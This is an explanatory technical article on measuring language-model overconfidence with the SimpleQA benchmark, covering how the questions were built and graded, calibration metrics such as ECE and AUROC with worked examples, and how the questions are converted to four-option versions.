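# Overconfidence of language models on SimpleQA questions, and what multiple-choice versions of the test show

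## What SimpleQA asks and what overconfidence means

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024 to test how much language models can recall without looking anything up. One of the questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) shows a language model that answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. That figure is misleading, because a reader who took it at face value would expect about one in fourteen such answers to be wrong.

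Overconfidence is how much a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy across many questions. SimpleQA is useful for studying it because the questions are hard and the answers are easy to check. Several researchers have rewritten the questions with four answer options, which makes a model's confidence easier to measure but changes the task. How well their results generalize depends partly on where the original questions came from.

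### Writing and checking the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote the questions to strict criteria. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer, so its wording had to specify the kind of answer required. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" fails because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct, a problem that "which city" avoids. The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about a television series would therefore name the season, though trainers could not meet this requirement just by adding "as of 2023" to a question. Each answer needed a supporting web page, and the question had to be answerable by the end of 2023 so that models with later training data would have no advantage. The Rosenblatt question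 easily meets these criteria, since it names the prize and the year and makes clear that the answer is a person.

Each question also had to draw an incorrect response from an OpenAI model. While writing a question, the trainer marked four responses to it from these models and had to replace the question if none was incorrect. A question that three of the four models answered correctly could still get in. For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues swapped one of these for GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and the test more informative about small models. OpenAI's public announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), words the rule more loosely, as a requirement that "most questions" trip up GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. On either wording, the set leans towards facts that GPT models get wrong, and some of the overconfidence that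 researchers measure on it may come from that choice.

A second trainer answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues removed the question if the two answers disagreed, or if the second trainer thought that it had more than one defensible answer or that the answer might change. They also required the trainers' sources to come from at least two different websites. Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions and matched the agreed answer on 94.4% of them. Of the 56 mismatches, 28 were errors by the automatic grader or the third trainer. The other 28 revealed real defects in the questions. For example, one question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying, and in another case reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The estimate that about 3%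 of the questions are faulty is based on these 28 cases.

SimpleQA's questions lean toward certain kinds of facts. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers and people 24.1%, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

### Grades and first scores

A ChatGPT model with a grading prompt compares each response with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, and not attempted if it leaves the answer out without contradicting it. For the Rosenblatt question, "Michio Sugeno" is correct, "I don't know" is not attempted, and "Geoffrey Hinton" is incorrect. "Possibly Geoffrey Hinton, though I'm not certain" is also incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer despite the hedge. The grades therefore don't reflect any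 doubt that a model expresses alongside its answer, so confidence has to be measured separately. The grader seems dependable, since Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

The first SimpleQA results, from late 2024, are now dated, but they show that models with similar scores can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined only 1.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the highest score, with 42.7% correct. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, got only 8.6% and 5.1% right. But GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 19.6% for Claude 3 Haiku, which declined about three-quarters of them.

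To reward this kind of restraint, Wei and colleagues report an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly and the percentage of attempted questions that it answers correctly. They concede that a model that scores below 50% gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. A cleaner scheme gives one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus *p* points for an error. With *p* = 9, the total is positive only if more than 90% of the attempted answers are correct, and no model in the 2024 comparison came near that.

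### SimpleQA Verified and current scores

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google reduced the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first addressed repetition, since 119 of the original questions were about when a Colombian municipality was founded. Keeping only one question per source page left 3,095 questions, and removing near-duplicates left 2,664. They dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had opted out of AI crawling. They then cut questions with over-represented answer types, especially dates, which left 1,218.

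Haas and colleagues then checked the answers against conflicting sources and discarded 145 of the 1,218 questions, about 12%, as ambiguous or impossible to settle. That is four times OpenAI's estimated error rate of 3%, but the two figures may be compatible. In earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, which favors questions with faulty answer keys because good models are marked wrong on them. Faulty keys also distort confidence measurements, since a model that is confident and right is scored as confident and wrong. If the 3% estimate holds for the full set, though, faulty keys can lower measured accuracy there by about three points at most.

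The original grading prompt required a numeric answer to be right to the last significant figure. When one model answered that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, it was graded incorrect because the reference answer is 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to numeric reference answers, usually about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must still match exactly. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4. They also instructed the grader to mark a response as not attempted if it lists several candidate answers without choosing one.

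Cleaning made the test easier, so SimpleQA Verified also leaves out 73 questions that all the leading models could answer. The two effects roughly cancel, so models score almost the same on average as on the original SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the 2025 comparison with 55.3% correct. GPT-5 got 50.9% and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%, but their accuracy on the questions they attempted was almost equal, at 53.8% and 54.1%. Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions, presumably the ones it found easier, so these last two figures are a poor measure of which model knows more.

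Scores have risen a good deal since. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% correct on SimpleQA Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) puts that model within a percentage point of Claude Mythos Preview. The older model got 70.2% right, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of its system card. For the original question set, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a third-party score table, lists 74.0% for ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro as of February 2026. Strong models of 2026 thus answer about seven in ten of these questions correctly from memory, compared with fewer than four in ten for GPT-4o. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores when models can use tools such as search.

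These percentages still depend on both what a model can recall and how readily it answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that, since August 2026, the organisation has added a line to each question that presents the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. The models it retested had declined 15% of questions on average, and with the added line they declined under 1%.

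Anthropic reports a net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, which is the penalty scheme above with *p* = 1. A reader might also want the two separate counts, because the net score can hide changes in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives September 2026 figures for AA-Omniscience, a different test of recall. The new model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

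### Measuring confidence against accuracy

In this literature, confidence is a number between 0 and 1 meant as the probability that an answer is right. Stated confidence is the number a model reports when asked. Raw confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the option it chooses. It is hard to get a trustworthy number of either kind for a free-form question, which the model answers in its own words. The measures below work the same way for both kinds.

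A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A single answer, such as the one about Geoffrey Hinton given at 93% confidence, cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get seven in every hundred such answers wrong. In 2024, Wei and colleagues measured calibration across many answers by asking models to give a best guess and state their confidence as a percentage. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but accuracy was consistently well below stated confidence.

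Suppose that a model gives *n* answers. Write $c_i$ for its confidence in answer *i*, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks more closely. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Chhikara uses bins 0.1 wide), takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

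$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(b) - \text{acc}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves the size of the numbers aside and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones, one compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts a tie as half:

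$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}(c_i>c_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(c_i=c_j)\Bigr]$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one; at 0.5 the confidence is useless for telling them apart.

An invented set of ten answers shows how the three measures come apart. Let the wrong answer at 93% be Geoffrey Hinton.

| Confidence bin | Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
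|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.97 right, 0.95 right, 0.93 wrong | 0.958 | 0.750 | 0.208 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.88 right, 0.85 wrong, 0.84 wrong | 0.857 | 0.333 | 0.523 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.77 wrong, 0.72 wrong, 0.71 wrong | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |

The ten confidences add up to 8.60, so average confidence is 0.86. Four answers are right, so accuracy is 0.40. The signed gap is therefore 0.46, which means the model is overconfident by 46 percentage points. For the ECE, the bins have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the weighted differences are 0.083, 0.157 and 0.220, which also add up to 0.46. The ECE equals the signed gap here because confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so taking absolute values doesn't change the sum.

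Pairing each of the four right answers with each of the six wrong ones gives 24 pairs for the AUROC. The right answers at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 are each higher than all six wrong ones. The right answer at 0.88 is higher than five of them but lower than the wrong answer Hinton, at 0.93. The right answer is therefore higher in 23 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.96.

So this model is badly overconfident even though it ranks its answers almost perfectly. The ranking is still useful, because someone who kept only the answers above 0.94 would keep three, all of them right. But that person would have to find the threshold by checking past answers, because the confidence values are too high to take literally. If they were accurate, even an answer at 0.71 would probably be right, but none of the answers in the lowest bin is.

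A second hypothetical model gets right every question the first got wrong, and vice versa. Its confidence in each answer is one minus the first model's, so the wrong Hinton answer at 0.93 becomes a right one at 0.07. This model gets six out of ten answers right at an average confidence of 0.14, so it is severely underconfident. Its ECE is again 0.46, and its AUROC is again 0.96. Those two figures alone can't distinguish the models, although the first model's confidence should be lower and the second's higher.

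A third variant shows that the signed gap can be zero even when confidence is wrong, because opposite errors cancel in the average. If we subtract 0.46 from every confidence in the original ten answers, average confidence equals accuracy and the gap is zero. But the model is now underconfident about its best answers and still overconfident about its worst.

| Invented model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC |
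|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten answers | 0.86 | 0.40 | +0.46 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Upside-down version | 0.14 | 0.60 | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Original, confidence lowered by 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The AUROC stays the same because none of these changes affects how the right answers rank against the wrong ones. The changes also show that a uniform cut in confidence is a crude fix. Temperature scaling, a standard correction covered later, instead rescales the model's scores by one fitted number.

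The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but this matters little on hard free-form questions. Confidence cannot fall below zero, so underconfidence can never add more to the ECE than the model's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini answers 8.6% of the original questions correctly, so underconfidence can add at most 0.086, and an ECE of 0.5 or more would have to come mostly from overconfidence. When a model is given four options, its accuracy rises and so does this limit, which makes the ECE much harder to interpret without the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

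## Why confidence in free-form answers is hard to measure

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. It does not compute a probability for the answer as a whole. To find out how confident a model is that Michio Sugeno won the Rosenblatt Award, a researcher has to estimate this from the token probabilities, the variation among repeated answers, a confidence figure the model writes on request, or the model's assessment of an answer it has already given. On SimpleQA, these methods give very different results for the same model.

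### The probability of the answer string

One method takes the question *x* and the model's answer, a string *s* of *L* tokens, and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

The result is the probability of writing exactly that string. But "Sugeno", "Michio Sugeno" and "It was Michio Sugeno" are all the same answer to the Rosenblatt question, and each string has only part of that answer's probability. Suppose every word is one token, and the first word is "Geoffrey" with probability 0.35, "Michio" with 0.30, "It" with 0.20 and "Sugeno" with 0.15. Suppose also that the rest of each answer follows with certainty.

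| String | Token probabilities | String probability |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.35 × 1 | 0.35 |
| Michio Sugeno | 0.30 × 1 | 0.30 |
| It was Michio Sugeno | 0.20 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Sugeno | 0.15 | 0.15 |

This model assigns a probability of 0.65 to Sugeno and 0.35 to Hinton, but its most likely single string is the wrong answer, "Geoffrey Hinton". It would give that answer if it always wrote the most probable next token. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. Their example is "computer" and "PC", two strings that compete for probability although they can mean the same thing.

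Longer strings also get lower probabilities, because every uncertain token multiplies the total by a number below one. If each word has probability 0.9, "Michio Sugeno" has a probability of 0.81. "Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" has ten words and a probability of 0.35, though it gives the same answer.

A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both strings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this has little theoretical justification. It can also easily mislead. Suppose that "Michio" has probability 0.4 and every other word has probability 1. The geometric mean is then 0.63 for the two-word answer and 0.91 for the ten-word sentence, so adding predictable words makes the answer look more confident even though the name is just as doubtful.

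### Agreement among repeated samples

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and take the share of responses that give the same answer. In the invented example, about 65 of 100 responses would name Sugeno, which matches the combined probability of the three wordings. The person counting gets this total only by treating the three wordings as one answer.

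Kuhn and colleagues automate this step by using a small language model to check whether two responses, read together with the question, imply each other. If they do, they count as one answer. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand and found this method 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on a second set. Mistakenly merging different answers raises the measured confidence, and separating equivalent ones lowers it.

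The share also depends on how the researcher samples. With only ten responses, a true share of 65% will often come out as 50% or 80%. The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, matters even more. At temperature zero, a model repeats its most likely response every time, so the model in the example would name Hinton in all 100 responses.

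More sampling doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 99 TriviaQA questions. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. These numbers are very small, but they show that a model's answers can all agree and still be wrong.

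In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors more systematically, using up to 30 paraphrases of each question and several instructions and sampling settings. They call a confident error a confabulation if the model doesn't answer correctly under any of these variations. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, signals from inside the model were more informative about confabulations than anything in its output.

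### Stated confidence

A researcher can also ask the model, in the same prompt as the question, to state a confidence such as "95%" with its answer. This works with any chat model, including commercial ones whose token probabilities are not available.

Stated confidence also worked better than one might expect. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with agreement. Tian and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on human feedback, which turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, had damaged the model's underlying probabilities, and they found such damage in Llama-70B.

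Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.234 when it gave one guess and 0.065 when it gave four. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, asking for four guesses cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.350 to 0.198, which is still high. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated with one guess, the ECE rose slightly, from 0.024 to 0.041.

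Models state their confidence in coarse steps. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. Roughly one in seven of all its answers was therefore wrong with a stated confidence of 100, and no confidence threshold can separate those errors from the right answers with the same score. The questions were multiple-choice or mathematical, so the exact figures may not carry over to free-form recall.

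A model's stated confidence depends on the scale and wording used to ask for it. Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual one, while a scale from 60 to 100 left the ratings bunched near the top. To test wording, Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, or asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from one. Confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for 4% to 9% of answers it crossed a threshold of 80%. Someone using that threshold to decide which answers to check would therefore check a somewhat different set after rewording the prompt.

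### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence and called it P(True). This method turns a free-form answer into a two-option question, so the answer's length and wording are no longer part of the calculation.

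Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and no chat training. When the prompt contained only the question and a proposed answer, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. Calibration improved when the prompt began with 20 solved examples. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. For a question about the third president of the United States, the attempts might include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and the model would then judge whether Monroe is right. With these aids, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general.

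A model has difficulty judging its own answers because it wrote them on the basis of their high probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers.

Newer chat models tend to err in the other direction. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that the P(True) of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, clustered near 100% on TriviaQA. Any threshold that kept a useful share of the right answers also let through about 24% of the wrong ones. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model is more inclined to accept a claim when it appears in the prompt, especially if the model has little information on the subject. Such a model might give 60% to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked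 separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

To test this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, asked about each candidate separately and added up the confidences, with a correction for candidates that meant the same thing. At most one candidate can be right, so the total should not exceed 1, but it often did. It was also higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. This supports their explanation, although wrong answers are only a rough sign that a model lacks information.

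### SimpleQA's own calibration tests

Wei and colleagues ran two calibration tests in 2024 on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. They published the results as curves, without an expected calibration error (ECE) or any other summary figure. For the stated-confidence test, they sorted the answers into 15 equal-width bins. All four models overstated their confidence, but o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini.

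The other test involved asking each question 100 times at temperature 1 and comparing the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. It used 30 bins with equal numbers of questions, or about 144 per bin if it covered the full set. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. o1-preview was therefore close to calibrated when its confidence was measured by answer frequency, even though the confidence it stated was too high.

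The frequency test may make o1-preview look less overconfident than it is. The researchers grouped answers by exact string match, so "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" would count as different answers, and the top answer's frequency would be too low. Grouping by meaning would raise many of the frequencies without raising accuracy as much, and might show that even o1-preview is somewhat overconfident. The effect is probably modest, because the prompt gave the answer its own field, which encourages short replies.

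### Later results on free-form questions

*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a benchmark of short factual questions in Chinese, repeated the stated-confidence test with more models. All of them were overconfident when they stated confidence above 50%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, calibration improved with each increase in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin provide the most useful comparison because they applied several methods to the same SimpleQA questions. They sampled 1,000 questions and left out 86 on which Gemini 2.5 Flash returned a refusal error.

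| Source of the confidence | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Stated confidence, ten guesses | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| String probability | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| P(True) corrected for rival answers, averaged with agreement | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

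GPT-4.1's ECE ranges from 0.22 to 0.55 across the four uncorrected methods, so a calibration figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. The ranking of the methods also varies by model. Asking for ten guesses gives a lower ECE than P(True) for GPT-4.1 but a higher one for Gemini.

String probability had the highest AUROC for both models, despite its theoretical defects. Much of this is due to the prompt, which asked for a concise phrase and gave two examples, leaving little room for alternative wordings or differences in length. Wang and Stengel-Eskin warn that the method depends on answers having a standard form.

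The paper's own method, in the last row of the table, divides an answer's P(True) by the sum of P(True) for that answer and its rivals whenever the sum exceeds 1, then averages the result with sample agreement. The division alone cuts GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.547 to 0.164, so much of the overconfidence in P(True) disappears when the values for competing answers can't add up to more than 1.

### Errors in grading

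Measuring calibration also requires grading every answer, and a program or another language model usually grades free-form text. A grader that rejects right answers inflates measured overconfidence, just as a faulty answer key does. Meyer and colleagues first graded answers by matching them against TriviaQA's accepted answers, but this method did not match "Hazell" with "James Hazell". They then checked by hand, correcting several grades and dropping one disputed question, which removed five of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and four of Sonnet's 12.

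Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyzed how grading errors affect AUROC. Random errors pull it towards 0.5 but favor no confidence measure over another. Errors that correlate with the confidence measure are a bigger problem. For example, some popular scoring rules that count overlapping words give long answers lower scores, and string probability is also lower for long answers. Because both depend on length, string probability looks better at predicting whether an answer is right than it is. Under these rules, answer length alone performed competitively as a confidence score, but it came last when language models graded the answers.

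Language-model graders also agreed best with human judgments in a check of 450 answers. But Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and to supply the confidence, because its errors in the two roles may coincide. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's comparison has this weakness, since GPT-4.1 graded the SimpleQA answers, including its own. However, one of the researchers checked 100 of the grades and disagreed with only 1.

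The grader is a minor source of error on SimpleQA. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, the grader wrongly rejected 15 of about 960 right answers. At that rate, a model with a true accuracy of 40% would score about 0.6 percentage points too low, which is small compared with the gaps in the table.

### Questions left unattempted

When a model declines a question, there is no answer to check its confidence against. The questions it does answer are not a random sample, since models presumably decline the ones they find hardest. In the original SimpleQA comparison, o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini only 0.9%, although their accuracy was almost the same.

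Declining questions can change how overconfident a model appears. In an invented example, a model gets 35 of 50 questions right at an average confidence of 0.90, and 5 of another 50 right at an average confidence of 0.50. If it has to answer all 100, its average confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.40, a gap of 0.30. If it declines the second 50, its average confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy is 0.70, a gap of 0.20.

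| Treatment of the second 50 questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has to answer them | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The researcher leaves them out | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The researcher counts them as wrong, at zero confidence | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Measured overconfidence falls by a third or by two-thirds, even though the model's answers to the first 50 questions do not change. Counting refusals as errors also makes a confidence measure seem better at detecting mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that detection methods flag open expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors, although readers can easily notice "I don't know" without such methods. Wei and colleagues asked for a best guess, which should discourage refusals, but they do not report how many refusals remained in their calibration tests.

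### What four fixed options solve

Rewriting each question with four numbered options removes most of these difficulties. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with SimpleQA and told the models to reply with a single digit. They then read the probabilities of the tokens for 1 to 4 at the point where the answer begins. The probability of the chosen digit is the model's raw confidence. This measure needs only one response, and answer length does not affect it because there are no token probabilities to multiply together. Some digit tokens include a leading space, so Kumaran and colleagues matched those variants as well.

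Multiple-choice questions also have a fixed set of answers. Sugeno appears once, in one spelling, and any probability assigned to him leaves less for the other three options. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had to generate rival answers to get the same effect. A program can grade the response by comparing the digit with the key, so no second model is needed. If the prompt offers no way to decline, every question yields a confidence, so refusals don't bias the sample.

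Kadavath and colleagues had already found that their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options had letters and the model had to give only the letter. Calibration was worse when a model had to write out the option in full. Models fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated even with lettered options, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this on three tests.

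In a multiple-choice test, however, the probabilities describe only a choice among the listed options. A model that picks Sugeno from a list with a confidence of 0.9 might never have produced his name without it. When Kadavath and colleagues changed the list in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by replacing the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely.

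## How a SimpleQA question is turned into a four-option question

SimpleQA provides one right answer for each question and no wrong ones, so a researcher making a four-option version has to add three wrong options, or foils, to each question. The foils affect how hard the new question is and how much a model can work out without knowing the answer.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have added wrong options to SimpleQA questions in two ways. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, a study of when models change their minds, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used wrong options that all look plausible. In a 2026 study of whether models act on their confidence, Kumaran and colleagues used one wrong option close to the correct answer and two that are easier to rule out.

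### From question to confidence

In the 2026 procedure, Kumaran and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, to write a similar, a dissimilar and an unrelated foil for each question. They then listed the four options under the question, numbered 1 to 4. They instructed the model under test to choose the option it thought was correct and to reply with a single number, with "no spaces, no punctuation, no words". The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the next token should be a digit.

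Suppose that, for the Rosenblatt question, the model assigns a probability of 0.66 to the digit 2 at that point, 0.27 to 3, 0.04 to 1 and 0.01 to 4. The remaining 0.02 belongs to other tokens, such as words that might begin a sentence. The model answers 2 with a raw confidence of 0.66.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reuses the conversion and calculates calibrated confidence from the probabilities of the four digits alone. The 0.02 assigned to other tokens is therefore dropped, and option 2 has 0.66/0.98, or about 0.67, before the temperature correction. The difference is small as long as the model follows the instruction. The follow-up's prompt is stricter about this and requires "ONLY A SINGLE DIGIT (1-4)" on the first line, with no other characters.

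In the 2026 study, Kumaran and colleagues limited GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 80B to three tokens of output, but they allowed DeepSeek 5,000 because it wrote at length despite the instruction. If a model discusses the options before it gives a digit, its probabilities at that digit depend partly on what it has just written, which could push its confidence towards 100%. The other models always gave their most probable token, but the researchers sampled DeepSeek's answers randomly at a temperature of 0.7, because its probabilities were not available otherwise. DeepSeek could therefore choose an option to which it had assigned a lower probability than another.

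The researchers used 1,000 converted questions for calibration and a separate 1,000 for the main experiments. They fitted each model's scaling temperature on the calibration questions and applied it to the others, so the test answers could not influence the fit. Both sets had the same kinds of foils, however, so the fitted temperature may not be right for four-option questions with harder foils.

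The 2025 study had no such split for SimpleQA. Kumaran and colleagues converted 2,000 questions and read the digit probabilities after the words "My answer is:". They had already fitted a scaling temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, and they used that value throughout. The SimpleQA confidences were therefore corrected with a temperature fitted on a different task with a different number of options. They may be well calibrated, but the latitude fit can't show that they are.

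### Two versions of the award question

Both papers use the Rosenblatt question as their example.

| Position | Kumaran and colleagues, 2025 | Kumaran and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toshiyuki Yamasaki | Linus Pauling (dissimilar foil) |
| 2 | Michio Sugeno (correct) | "Michael Sugeno" (correct) |
| 3 | Yoshio Ikebe | Kazuo Tanaka (similar foil) |
| 4 | Hiroshi Inose | Golden Gate (unrelated foil) |

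In the 2025 version, all four options are Japanese names. A model that knows nothing about the award or these people has little basis for choosing among them, and a guess has a 25% chance of being right.

The 2026 version is easier. Golden Gate is not a person, so it cannot be the answer to a question that begins with "Who". Linus Pauling was a chemist who died in 1994, so he almost certainly did not receive an award in 2010. A model that has never come across the Rosenblatt Award can eliminate both and choose between Sugeno and Tanaka, with a 50% chance of being right. Its confidence is then mostly about which of those two is more likely, a much narrower question than who won the award.

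The correct option also misprints the name of the recipient, Michio Sugeno, as "Michael". The error may be only in the paper. But Kumaran and colleagues list the "ground truth" alongside the wrong options when they describe what Gemma 3 12B generated, which suggests that the model may have written out the correct option too. If so, the error could be in the test itself, and other correct answers may also have been changed. A model might then reasonably be less confident in "Michael" even though it knew the real name.

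### What the papers leave out

In their 2025 preprint, Kumaran and colleagues say almost nothing about how they made the foils. They name Gemma 3 12B as the source and give one example, but the placeholder "detail needed here" appears where the method should be. They also mention a held-out set of 10,000 SimpleQA questions, more than twice as many as the benchmark contains. They probably counted each question once for every experimental condition in which they asked it.

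Their latitude questions show what a full description would look like. For each city, they made the wrong option by raising or lowering the correct latitude by 50%, so the options for Ban Pa Sak were 16.8 and 25.3. GPT-4o got 93% of these questions right, which was too easy, so they reduced the gap to 6.25% of the correct latitude, and its accuracy fell to 77.9%. Anyone can reproduce these options, and the drop shows how much accuracy depends on the wrong option. Wrong names can't be chosen by such a simple rule, so the missing prompt is more of a problem.

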